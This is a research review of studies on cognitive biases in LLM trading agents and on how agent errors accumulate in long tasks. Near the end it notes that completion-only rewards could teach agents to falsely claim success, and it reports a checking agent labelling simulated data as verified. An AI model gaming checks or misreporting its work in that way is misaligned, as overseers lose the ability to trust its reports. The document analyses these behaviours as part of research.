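Ouyang and Sui also had DeepSeek score the agents' notes from 0 to 1 for signs of the disposition effect. When the price was above 14, the scores rose by 0.06 for lessons and 0.018 for plans. But they instructed DeepSeek to give "profit-locking" a score of 0.5, even though a sensible owner of an overpriced share should lock in profits.

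### Bubbles and the models that produce them

Averaged across all markets, the price rose above 14 in the early periods and later fell back, as it often does when people trade in such experiments. But the models differed enormously. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) had earlier run almost the same market for 30 periods, with six models and with people. The table shows how far the price typically was from 14 (the square root of the average squared distance) in markets where all traders were of one kind.

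| Traders | 20-period markets (2026) | 30-period markets (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.7 | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.3 | – |
| GPT-4o | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2 | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.03 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | – | 5.1 |
| Grok-2 | – | 4.2 |
| People | – | 20.7 |

Llama 3.1 produced severe bubbles, but its successor, Llama 3.3, produced almost none. The share was worth 14 in both studies, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet traded close to that value only in the earlier one. The studies used different prompts and numbers of periods, and Henning and colleagues ran only three markets per model, so some of the gap may be chance. A model does not seem to have a fixed tendency to form bubbles. Even the worst models stayed much closer to the true value than people did.

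Mixing models gave equally varied results. In two of Henning and colleagues' three mixed markets, the price stayed near 14, but the third produced a clear bubble. Ouyang and Sui found that a steadier model sometimes restrained a bubble-prone one and sometimes followed it in bidding prices up.

In the markets with only DeepSeek V3, the price hardly ever left 14, so the agents almost never had a gain or a loss. The estimated disposition effect must therefore come mainly from markets where the price moved. Ouyang and Sui write that the bias persists across all their models, but their regressions pool the models and so can't show this.

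For the same reason, the calm markets in the earlier study are not evidence against a disposition effect. Henning and colleagues did not test for one, and a trader who never has a gain or a loss can't show one. Their most useful data would come from the Gemini 1.5 Pro markets, where the price fell well below 14 before recovering. Agents that bought near the bottom would later have had gains on a share that was still underpriced, so if they sold it then, overpricing could not be the reason.

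### Prompts that enlarge or shrink bubbles

Ouyang and Sui then tested twenty ways of thinking, such as following price trends, by adding instructions to every agent's prompt that encouraged or discouraged one of them. The table shows the results for six. Without any added instruction, the figure was 16.96. These figures appear to be average market prices. The article describes them as changes in the agents' reasoning, but the reasoning scores only go up to 1.

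| Target of the instruction | Encouraged | Discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that this time is different | 22.53 | 14.91 |
| Following price trends | 22.28 | 15.44 |
| Buying to resell at a higher price | 22.02 | 15.44 |
| Extrapolating past prices | 20.15 | 14.73 |
| Disposition effect | 15.22 | 16.45 |
| Loss aversion | 14.09 | 16.80 |

Prompts that encouraged agents to follow trends or believe in a new era raised prices by more than 5 units. Prompts that discouraged extrapolation brought the price close to 14, the share's constant value. The second result is not very surprising, since at least some of those prompts told agents to concentrate on that value. A plain reminder of the value might have worked as well, and comparing the two would show whether naming a particular bias has any further effect.

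Neither instruction about the disposition effect changed prices by a statistically significant amount. Encouraging it lowered the price by 1.73, which is plausible because agents that hurry to take profits offer more shares for sale during a bubble. Encouraging loss aversion, a stronger dislike of losses than liking for equal gains, had a clear effect, bringing the price to 14.09, closer to the true value than any of the discouraging instructions did. A bias in individual traders can therefore make the market price more accurate.

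These results concern prices. They don't show whether the instructions changed how much an agent's purchase price affected its selling.

### Orders that look loss-averse

Hashimoto, Takayanagi and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models*, found much larger differences in selling between gains and losses. They told each model that it had 30,000 in cash and ten shares bought at 300 each, and asked for one order. The price had since risen to at most about 495 in some prompts and fallen to no less than about 182 in others. They also varied whether the price was at a record or had turned back from one. Each model answered 100 times per situation, and the table shows how often it sold.

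| Model | Gain, below an earlier peak | Loss, at a record low | Loss, above an earlier low |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85 | 10 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 | 26 | 35 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 87 | 7 | 20 |

When it held a gain and the price was at a record high, GPT-4o sold 97 times. The gap in sales between the record high and the record low is therefore 87 points, compared with 5 in Odean's data. But the prompt required the model to either sell or buy more shares, while a real investor usually does neither. With only those two options, a slight preference could produce a large gap.

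The prompt also asked the model to keep its portfolio balanced. That instruction can't explain the pattern, because the shares made up only about 9% of the model's wealth at the purchase price and at most about 14% after the largest rise. Balancing the portfolio would, if anything, have meant buying more shares in every situation.

A better explanation is that the models were following the familiar advice to buy low and sell high. The experimenters changed the current price but kept the purchase price at 300. A model that expects prices to return to earlier levels would sell at 450 and buy at 200 regardless of what it had paid. To isolate the effect of the purchase price, the experiment would need to vary only what the model had paid and keep the current price and its history the same.

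Varying the earlier peak did isolate the effect of price history. The purchase price and the range of current prices were the same in both situations with a gain, but GPT-4o sold 12 points less often when the share had already fallen from a higher peak. Hashimoto and colleagues interpret this as loss aversion measured from the peak. The result could equally reflect a forecast that a share below its peak has more room to rise.

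They also put up to five Llama agents into a simulated market with about 1,000 simpler, rule-based traders. In one run with five Llama agents, the agents placed 291 sell orders and 102 buy orders when the price was at a record high, though their total purchases and sales were almost equal. The prompt gave no true value for the share, so nobody can say whether those sales were mistakes.

### Agents that cut their losses

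*Too Smart to be Human* (Garcia, 2026) reports the opposite of the disposition effect. In a simulation with 3,859 trades over 252 trading days, agents behaved as if they were using a stop-loss, a rule to sell a share once it has fallen by a certain amount. Garcia attributes this partly to investment advice in the models' training text. The result comes from workshop slides, so it deserves less weight than a full report of the selling rates would.

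A stop-loss can also be a mistake, although Garcia's slides present the agents as more rational than people. If a share's future return does not depend on its past, selling because it has fallen below the purchase price makes no more sense than keeping it for that reason. The purchase price still influences the decision, but in the opposite direction to the disposition effect. A stop-loss is sensible when falling prices tend to keep falling, or when an investor can't afford a larger loss.

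*Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters* (Yee and Koh, 2026) reports a "near-zero" disposition effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a baseline of 0.06 compared with 1.60 for people. The 0.06 is hard to interpret because the paper defines the measure as the share of gains sold divided by the share of losses sold, for which 1 means no effect. A ratio of 0.06 would mean that the models sold losses about 17 times as readily as gains, a very strong effect in the opposite direction. If 0.06 is instead the difference between the two shares, it is slightly larger than the 0.05 that Odean found in people.

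The baseline also came from models instructed to play an analytical investor who decides by expected values, so it doesn't show what they would do without that instruction. A persona designed to bring out the bias raised the figure only to 0.21. Yee and Koh report that the measure gave inconsistent results when they split their data in half, and conclude that their method does not measure the disposition effect reliably.

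They also wrote scenarios to check whether models reason or follow a stereotype. In one, a company whose shares have gained 20% has just lost a major contract. In another, an investor must sell shares that have risen to restore the planned mix of shares and bonds. Selling the winner is correct in both, so an agent with a strong disposition effect would also choose correctly.

### Loss aversion from a persona

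*Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied whether agents keep a losing strategy. Its 32 agents traded five real American shares at 2024 prices. Each agent based its trades on either price patterns or company accounts, and could switch between these two styles every ten trading days. Half the agents had a persona that disliked losses. When an agent kept its style, the researchers scored how far its returns had fallen.

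In all four models tested, agents with the loss-averse persona scored significantly higher than the others. For GPT-4o mini, a randomly chosen loss-averse agent outscored a randomly chosen neutral one 84% of the time. A majority-following persona changed switching as predicted only in Qwen-2.5 72B, and one sensitive to mispriced shares did so in none of the models. The agents' behavior therefore only partly matched theories of human investors.

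This is evidence that models can act out loss aversion when a prompt describes it. When Li and colleagues removed the personas and divided the agents into random groups, the groups did not differ. That comparison checks the method but does not measure how loss-averse the models are by default, since random groups should not differ even if every agent is strongly loss-averse.

Keeping a trading style after poor returns is also closer to escalation of commitment than to the disposition effect, because an agent could keep its style and still sell all its losing shares.

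### Why the results differ

The studies gave agents different information and asked for different decisions. Hashimoto and colleagues reported the largest effect. Their models could see their unrealised gain, did not know the share's value, could not simply hold, and had to describe their emotions. Ouyang and Sui found an effect of a few percentage points in markets where the prompt called the agent rational, gave the true value and left out the average purchase price. This contrast suggests that agents may react more to a gain when the prompt displays it, but any of the other differences between the studies could also explain the gap in effect size.

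Nearly all the models in these simulations date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may behave differently, though the bias won't necessarily disappear as models improve. *Behavioral Economics of AI* compared models of different generations and sizes and found that more advanced ones often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs, but responded more like people in tasks about preferences. If the disposition effect comes from disliking losses, which is a preference, it could grow as models advance.

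A controlled test could use the earlier example of an investor who needs cash and owns two shares, bought at $30 and $80 and now both worth $50. The shares would have the same price history but different purchase dates. The experimenter would rule out taxes and randomly assign the purchase prices and the order of the shares. An agent without a disposition effect would sell each share about half the time. A second version could let the agent sell neither, because forcing a sale may exaggerate a weak preference. The experimenter could also test whether the display matters by running both versions with each share's gain or loss shown and with only the old trades listed.

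### Agents trading at live prices

Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) included newer models in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, an analysis of deployed agents on two trading platforms run by their own company. On the more recent one, users set up agents to trade cryptocurrency and other contracts at live prices, mostly with simulated money. Most of the active agents used Alibaba's qwen3.7-plus.

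Of 6,400 positions that agents opened and closed in June and July 2026, 43.2% could have gained at least 3% within 24 hours. Of these, agents closed 49.3% at a loss and kept at least half of the best available gain in 13.3%. At first, this looks like the opposite of selling winners too early.

But the calculation uses prices over a full day, while the agents in a sample from August typically held a position for only about two hours. In many cases, the price may have risen after the agent sold. The same figures could therefore come from agents that held winners until the gains disappeared or from agents that sold losers just before they recovered.

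Barton and colleagues also calculated how the trades would have turned out if an automatic rule had closed each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. The rule would have improved the average result per position by 0.39 percentage points. About 60% of the improvement came from avoiding liquidations, in which the platform closes a position because its losses have nearly used up the agent's deposit. None of the 16 exit rules they tested made a profit.

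The improvement suggests that agents kept some losing positions too long, but a disposition effect is only one possible reason. Many agents ran on a schedule, at intervals of 15 minutes to four hours, and couldn't react to a sudden fall between runs unless they had set a trigger in advance. The liquidations were also concentrated among agents that followed price trends at the highest trading frequency, which accounted for 62% of liquidations but only about 11% of positions. Trend-following agents at lower frequencies had no liquidations.

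The platform records every trade and values the agents' holdings about every two and a half minutes. Barton and colleagues could therefore count the gains and losses each agent held at each sale and calculate Odean's measure for the whole fleet.

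## How training could produce these patterns

Language models often anchor as people do, but they mostly disregard money already spent. In trading experiments, some agents sold winning investments early, while others sold losing ones to limit their losses. Any explanation of where the patterns come from also has to account for these differences.

The usual explanation is that models inherit biases from human writing. As an argument, it has three premises and a conclusion:

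- Human text contains many biased decisions.
- Pretraining teaches a model to reproduce them.
- Post-training does not remove them.
- Therefore, agents built on these models make the same biased decisions.

### What human text contains

Some passages show a bias openly, as when a manager says the firm has spent too much to stop now. Anchoring is harder to find in a single passage. If an estate agent writes that a house is worth $400,000, a reader can't tell from that sentence that the agent would have written $350,000 after seeing a lower asking price. A model could learn anchoring only from a correlation across many texts between the numbers people saw and the estimates they then wrote. Sensible writers also produce that correlation, because asking prices carry information about value, so a model that learns it has not necessarily copied an error.

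Social stereotypes are easier to trace. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. They checked whether each checkpoint gave a higher probability to a sentence that fits a stereotype than to a matching sentence that contradicts it. They also measured how much more often than chance the key words of each sentence appeared together in samples of the pretraining text.

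The models tended to prefer the stereotyped sentence where the text linked the stereotyped words more strongly. This correlation was absent before training and consistently significant from step 2,000 onwards. In OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in about the first 7% of pretraining, and later training changed it little overall.

The argument that models inherit human biases from their training text works well for stereotypes, because a stereotype is largely an association between words, and models learn such associations when they learn to predict text. The argument applies less clearly to the sunk-cost effect. That effect is a difference between decisions in two situations, and counting word pairs would not reveal it.

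### Models before and after instruction tuning

An earlier study pointed to post-training as the source. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, compared pretrained models with versions that developers had tuned to follow instructions. They tested three biases:

- The decoy effect is a change in preference between two products when a third, clearly worse one joins them.
- The certainty effect is an excessive preference for sure things. People show it when they take a certain $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000.
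- Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows.

Each score below is the difference in how often a model chose the option the bias favours between prompts designed to trigger the bias and neutral prompts.

| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, pretrained | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
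| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5, pretrained | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral, pretrained | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

All nine scores were higher after tuning. The decoy effect changed less consistently. In T5, for example, tuning raised it from −0.15 to 0.20 when the decoy favoured the cheaper product, but lowered it from 0.02 to −0.18 when the decoy favoured the more expensive one.

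These results do not show that tuning created the biases, because a pretrained model that answers at random or always picks the first option also scores about zero. Tuning may instead have made the models competent enough to express a bias they already had.

### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tried to separate these possibilities in a follow-up study, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on Tulu-2 and Flan, the instruction datasets that the models' developers had used. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, which change the order of the examples and the starting values of the new weights, for a total of twelve models.

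They then measured 32 biases in each model, including anchoring, escalation of commitment and the disposition effect. The escalation test came from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, whose scenarios don't isolate the effect of past spending.

To test whether biases come from pretraining or from instruction data, Itzhak and colleagues checked whether models had more similar bias scores when they shared a pretrained model or when they shared an instruction dataset. They used a silhouette score, which is 1 for tight, well-separated groups and about 0 for groups that overlap. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. Six models that other developers had built from Llama 2 and Mistral also grouped by pretrained model.

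The base model therefore seems to matter more than the instruction data, but 0.104 is still a weak grouping. A pattern across 32 biases also need not hold for each of them. These are the average scores for the three that matter here:

| Bias | OLMo with Tulu-2 | OLMo with Flan | T5 with Tulu-2 | T5 with Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Escalation of commitment | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
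| Disposition effect | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.07 | −0.01 |

Anchoring fits the conclusion, since it was stronger in T5 with either instruction dataset. Escalation was close to zero in every model. The disposition effect, if anything, depended more on the instruction data, but results varied too much between seeds to tell. For example, OLMo tuned on Tulu-2 scored 0.26 with one seed and −0.08 with another.

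The retraining also failed to reproduce the original Flan-T5's disposition score of −0.58. The three retrained versions averaged −0.01. To save money, Itzhak and colleagues had trained only a small set of added weights and used 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples.

A larger difficulty is that OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as pretraining text. Llama 2 and Mistral are more alike, which helps, but grouping models by base model still can't show that a base model learned its biases from biased human decisions.

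### What later training adds

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) looked for the mechanism inside models. They added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's wrong suggestion or a fake earlier answer attributed to the model. They searched for the attention heads that carried the cue's influence. In three of five models, resetting eight heads to the state they had without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of the switches to the wrong answer.

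Post-training apparently did not build this mechanism. When the researchers gave tuned models some of the base model's weights for the most important heads, the tuned models followed cues about as often as before. Most base models also followed cues in plain text. They seemed resistant in chat format mainly because they could rarely answer the questions at all. Tuning the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none with a misleading cue, made it follow cues in chat format as often as a model tuned on 939,000 examples.

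Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, the last stage of post-training in two open model families, increased the cues' influence in 12 of 13 comparisons. Developers can affect this influence through their choice of training recipe. Meta tuned the same Llama base with a different recipe, and in its version the cues raised the probability of the wrong answer by about 15 percentage points less.

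So for misleading cues, the premise that post-training does not remove a bias holds up well. None of this evidence concerns past spending.

### Advice against the errors

Newer models may not simply inherit human biases, because they often seem to err in the opposite direction from people. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested six biases in seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, using scenarios from the same benchmark as the instruction-data experiment. Only anchoring moved answers in the human direction. Framing moved them the opposite way. Escalation of commitment, confirmation bias and loss aversion also leaned the opposite way in all seven models, but Kraishan used only five scenarios per bias, which is too few to be sure. Letting models reason for longer did not reliably reduce any of these shifts.

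If a model learned only from examples of biased human behavior, that could explain a weak human bias in the model, but not a reversed one. Human text also contains advice against these biases. People who write about the sunk cost fallacy often warn against it, and investment guides tell readers to cut their losses. A model trained on both examples and warnings could learn to follow either.

Garcia turns this objection into a theory, called normative-descriptive divergence. Normative text describes what people should do, while descriptive text records what they do. Garcia argues that training data is skewed towards normative text. The theory predicts that agents will err less than people, or even overcorrect, on fallacies that many published texts warn against, such as sunk costs and the disposition effect. It predicts that agents will behave more like people when a habit is common but seldom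 discussed, which might be true of searching only for the name that somebody has just suggested.

Garcia's main evidence comes from the trading simulation in which agents cut their losses. When shares suddenly became popular on social media, which tends to make people buy, the agents' purchases fell by 45%. But the shock also raised trading costs. Agents whose persona was meant to follow the crowd mentioned those costs in 61.1% of their explanations for not trading.

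The personas may also have contributed. *Online Appendix 1*, which appears to describe the same simulation, includes one persona told to avoid viral shares and another, the "dividend seeker", told to avoid AMC and GME, the two shares that went viral. The dividend seeker reduced its buying most. It had the same instruction before the shock, so the instruction can't explain the whole drop, but it makes the result weaker evidence about pretraining.

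The appendix strengthens Garcia's case in one respect. Prices in that simulation moved at random around the same small upward trend, so past losses didn't help predict future returns. A fall in price would therefore give a rational trader no reason to sell, but an agent that had learned the advice to cut losses might sell anyway.

Anchoring is a problem for the theory because models still show it even though it is among the best-known biases. The kind of advice may matter as much as the amount. "Ignore what you have already spent" is enough to settle a sunk-cost question, but "beware of the first number you see" doesn't provide a better number. If this is right, models should avoid the fallacies that the standard advice is enough to resolve.

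Knowing about a bias does not always prevent it, though. In a talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), the finance professor Clifton Green reported that models extrapolated strongly from past share returns even though they demonstrably knew the relevant behavioural finance concepts. The theory also fits poorly with the finding in *Behavioral Economics of AI* that more advanced models respond more like people in tasks about preferences.

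Researchers can also use the theory to explain almost any result after the fact, by attributing a bias to training text that shows people acting on it, and the absence of a bias to text that warns against it. To test the theory properly, they would have to count the examples and warnings for each bias in an open training corpus, and predict the models' behaviour from those counts before measuring it.

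### Rewards for finished tasks

Agents could also learn to persist because of how they're rewarded, without copying anyone. According to *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), developers mostly train search agents with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, so an agent gets 0 even when it correctly concludes that it can't find the answer.

Suppose an agent is stuck on a repair. Another attempt has probability *p* of success and costs *c*. A finished repair earns 1, and stopping with an accurate report earns *s*. If the agent makes one more attempt and stops if it fails, it earns on average

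*p* + (1 − *p*) × *s* − *c*

This is better than stopping now, which earns *s*, whenever

*p* × (1 − *s*) > *c*

The table uses a 2% chance of success.

| Reward for a justified stop | Cost of an attempt | Stop now | Try once more | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.020 | Continue |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.510 | Continue |
| 0 | 0.015 | 0 | 0.005 | Continue |
| 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.500 | 0.495 | Stop |

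If training rewards only completion, the agent should continue as long as it has any chance of success. Rewarding a justified stop doesn't change this if attempts carry no penalty, because the agent can try again and collect the same reward later. A penalty for each attempt would by itself make stopping optimal, but only once the chance of success fell below 1.5%. Adding the reward for stopping raises that threshold to 3%.

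*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) proposes a fixed reward for any response that ends in abstention. This makes abstaining better than giving an answer that is probably wrong. But an agent that can keep trying and abstain later also needs an incentive to stop early.

*Bench2Robust* (2026) describes a real reward with a similar gap. A completed task earns up to 1, falling with the number of steps but never below 0.3. An unfinished task earns at most 0.3, based on how many of the required actions the agent took, regardless of the number of steps. Apart from a separate penalty for repeated calls, continuing therefore can't lower a stuck agent's reward. *Bench2Robust* notes that the reward has no positive term for correctly giving up. Training relies instead on separate constraints and on practice with tasks that the agent can't complete.

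An agent can learn behaviour that isn't optimal under its reward. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a hard task, stops early in four of them, and continues in the other four, one of which succeeds, earning a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.125 overall, 0.25 for continuing and 0 for stopping. Training that favours above-average attempts will make the agent continue more often. If the task is impossible, all eight attempts earn zero, so the agent learns nothing from them. Persistence on impossible tasks would therefore have to carry over from training on hard ones.

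This could explain why some agents in ImpasseBench used all their steps, but it would not be a sunk-cost effect, because the formula doesn't include past spending. The same reward could also teach agents to stop too soon and claim success, because a false claim sometimes passes an imperfect check and admitting failure always earns zero.

There is little direct evidence that rewards cause persistence. *DeLoop* (2026) cites an earlier study, RAGEN, which found that reinforcement learning over many turns can trap agents in repetitive reasoning. But repetition could also arise from how a model processes its own earlier text.

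### Mistaking actions for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (2021) explains how a model could persist even if everyone in its training data decided perfectly. Suppose the data include records of engineers repairing slow data jobs. The engineers usually know the cause from a conversation that the record leaves out. They work on the database in 90% of steps when it is the cause, and in only 20% when it isn't.

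A reader of such a record can learn about the cause from what the engineer does. If the database was equally likely to be at fault or not, the probability after one step of work on it is

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 82%

and after two steps it is

0.9² ÷ (0.9² + 0.2²) ≈ 95%

A model that makes this inference will predict the records well, but the same inference can mislead it when it acts as an agent. It has had no such conversation, so if it picks the database by chance and works on it for two steps, the probability that it picked correctly should still be 50%. If it reads those steps as it would read an engineer's, it treats its own actions as evidence for the theory behind them, becomes 95% confident and carries on.

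The paper calls these errors delusions. They arise when something missing from the record influenced both the actions and the results. If the engineers had known only what the record contains, their actions would have added no information. The paper proposes training models to treat their own actions as choices they made, and to learn about the task only from the results.

Models may also continue a pattern without inferring anything from it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies why small models repeat a call they have just seen fail, and separates the effect of the error message from that of the call's own text. It cites earlier work in which the more often a sentence had appeared, the more likely it was to appear again. A likely mechanism is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next.

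Neither mechanism requires pride, regret or a sense of ownership, so both would fit the finding that agents switched away from a dead end about equally often whether they were told it was their own or a predecessor's, although that test was weak. Sinha and colleagues also found that Gemma 3 12B did a long task more reliably when it could see only its most recent turns. But earlier errors did not cause further mistakes in Qwen3's reasoning mode, so training can apparently weaken their influence.

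### Whether some anchoring is unavoidable

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, argue that no amount of training can eliminate anchoring, because it follows from how language models process text. Their anchoring theorem has two assumptions. One is causal masking, which means that each position in the text can draw only on earlier positions. The other is that attention weights are never negative and that at least one position gives some weight to an earlier one. From these they derive

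I(estimate; anchor | question) > 0

The left side is the mutual information between the estimate and the anchor, or how much the estimate reveals about which anchor the model saw. They reason that attention always carries some trace of the anchor forward, so the estimate must contain some information about it.

The assumptions mostly hold for current models. Wu and colleagues note possible exceptions, including models that attend to only a limited window of text, and state-space models, which compress earlier text into a running summary. Qwen3-Next, for example, uses ordinary attention in only a quarter of its layers, but one such layer is enough to satisfy the attention assumption.

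The conclusion does not follow from the two assumptions. A model could process the prompt normally until its last layer, which outputs 40% whatever its input. This model would satisfy both, but its estimate would not depend on the anchor. Real models do not work like this, but their later layers can also cancel or discard a signal that earlier layers picked up.

Positive mutual information also doesn't establish anchoring, which Wu and colleagues define as an estimate that rises with an irrelevant anchor. The mutual information would be positive even if the estimate moved away from the anchor or only became more variable.

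Their figure for the size of the effect can't be right either. They estimate that a typical model with 32 layers retains at least 3.2 nats (a unit of information) about the anchor. But their experiment used only two anchors per question, one low and one high, and knowing which one the model saw takes at most 0.69 nats. They describe the 3.2 as a rough estimate, but it is more than four times the maximum.

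Wu and colleagues tested twelve models that are now old, including GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3. An anchor had a stronger effect in the first of eight sentences than in the last, and a curve based on their theory fitted the decline well. This is evidence that position mattered in those models. It doesn't show that anchoring can never reach zero, and in Bose's later experiment, gpt-oss-120B had a median anchoring index of zero on questions about known facts.

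They also predicted that the position of an anchor would affect people by 0.35 to 0.55 standard deviations, and they report an effect of 0.52. But the averages they give for the two groups, 0.51 and 0.68, with standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.23, imply an effect of about 0.79, well above the predicted range.

A number early in the context is available to every later step of processing, so a model has to learn when to disregard it. How well it learns this depends on its training.

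### Experiments that would separate the causes

Inheritance, completion rewards and the influence of a model's own earlier text could all contribute to persistence in the same agent. They make different predictions about what would change it:

| Experiment | Inherited from human decisions | Taught by completion rewards | Caused by its own earlier text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test checkpoints from all stages of training | Persistence appears in pretraining | Appears in reinforcement learning | Appears in pretraining |
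| Remove biased decisions from the pretraining text | Weaker | No change | No change |
| Add training that rewards completion alone | No change | Stronger | No change |
| Rewrite the agent's past actions as a report | No change | No change | Weaker |

Researchers could start the first experiment now, because the developers of OLMo 2 have published checkpoints from every stage of training. Yahia and colleagues have already used these checkpoints to study stereotypes, and others could use them to test for anchoring and sunk-cost effects.

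Changing the pretraining text is harder, since nobody could find every biased decision in a large corpus. Researchers could avoid this problem by inventing a habit. They could write thousands of documents in which people favour projects that began on a Tuesday, and thousands more that warn against doing so, then train small models on the examples, the warnings, both or neither. If the examples alone made a model favour such projects, it would have inherited the habit. If adding the warnings removed or reversed the habit, the result would support Garcia's theory.

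Researchers could isolate the influence of earlier text by training a model only on records from a program that always makes the best decision, using information the records leave out. The model would have no human bias to inherit and no reward for finishing, so if it still persisted with its own random first choices, the cause would have to be how it interprets its earlier actions.

An experiment on rewards should train two identical copies of one model. One copy would earn a reward only for completing a task. The other would also earn a reward for stopping when that was justified, and would lose some reward for each attempt. Researchers would then give both copies impossible tasks and randomly vary the stated amount of past spending. If the completion-only copy persisted more overall, that would suggest the reward was the cause. For this to be a sunk-cost effect, the agent would also have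 to persist more when the stated spending was higher.

All these experiments need several runs of each version. In the instruction-data experiment, the three copies of T5 tuned on Tulu-2 differed only in their random seeds, but their anchoring scores were 0.28, 0.29 and −0.01.

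## What the patterns cost in long tasks and how recovery works

An early mistake usually does more harm in a long run than in a short one, because more of the later work depends on it. If the agent with the slow data job blames the wrong component, it wastes at most ten steps in a ten-step run. In a run of several hundred steps, it may also write tests for the new queries and change other programs to match them before it measures anything.

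### How errors add up over a run

Suppose each step has a 1% chance of an error, and a single uncorrected error ruins the run. The chance of finishing 100 steps is then

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If the agent catches and undoes 90% of its errors, only 0.1% of steps leave an error behind, and the chance becomes

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

The agent would finish half of its runs of about 69 steps without recovery, and half of its runs of about 690 steps with it.

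This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent is equally likely to catch any of them. A persistent bias breaks both assumptions. An agent that wrongly believes the database is slow may choose the wrong fix, misread a log and write a misleading test, all because of that belief.

Linked errors do not always lower the success rate. Suppose one run in ten starts from a false belief that makes 10% of its steps wrong, while the other nine have no errors. The average error rate is still 1%, but all the errors fall in 10% of the runs, so the other 90% finish without needing to recover.

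The patterns make it harder to recover from errors. If errors are independent, adding a second check that catches 90% of those the first one misses raises the share of runs that finish from 90% to about 99%. But if the remaining errors come from a belief that both checks rely on, the second check catches none of them and the share stays at 90%. Retrying has the same weakness. With independent errors and no checks, retrying each failed run once would raise success from 37% to 60%. But if the false belief comes from the request itself, like the engineer's guess about the database, the retry starts from the same belief.

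### Where errors enter failed runs

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced errors through 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. A Claude model read the whole record of each run and identified the earliest fault that led to the failure, when the failure became visible, and whether anything in the record had contradicted the error.

In the 88 runs from the larger of two collections, the fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run. Evidence of the error appeared before the failure in 68 of the 95 runs (72%), but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs they never mentioned the evidence, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. One checking agent noted that its distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

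An agent, tool or checker flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31%). Agents responded in 34 runs, usually by retrying or changing the plan, but no response completely removed the faulty belief or data. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so it recurred.

The results look bleak partly because the study sampled only failed runs. A run in which the agent fully removed a fault might well have succeeded and been excluded, so the study can't show how often agents recover. Looking for the earliest fault also favours early steps, although human annotators who had marked the decisive mistake in the same 88 runs placed it within one step of the model's choice 59% of the time.

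Software outside the agents may have caused some of the failures. In 55% of the 29 runs by a system called Magentic-One, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

Wang, Wen and colleagues also had the annotating model judge whether returning the agents to their state just before the fault would have been enough. It judged that this would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping, so the restored agents would have repeated it. The model based these judgements on the records, and nobody reran the tasks to check them.

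### How failures change as tasks get longer

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduced HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens tasks in a controlled way, either by inserting necessary steps or by joining several tasks together. It defines a task's length as the smallest number of actions that could complete it, so a purchase that requires eight actions is still a short task even if an agent takes fifty. The researchers collected more than 3,100 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, using GPT-5 and Claude 4 models that are now old.

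As tasks got longer, success generally held steady or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came very early for web tasks and later for operating system and database tasks, while even small extensions made robot tasks much harder.

If the error rate were constant, success would fall fastest at the start. At 1% per step, the first hundred steps would lower the chance of success by 63 percentage points and the next hundred by only 23. A plateau followed by a drop suggests that errors become more frequent as the run goes on, perhaps because the growing record misleads or distracts the agent. But the researchers plotted success against the number of subtasks, and later subtasks may add more actions than earlier ones. Plotting success against the minimum number of actions required would help separate these explanations.

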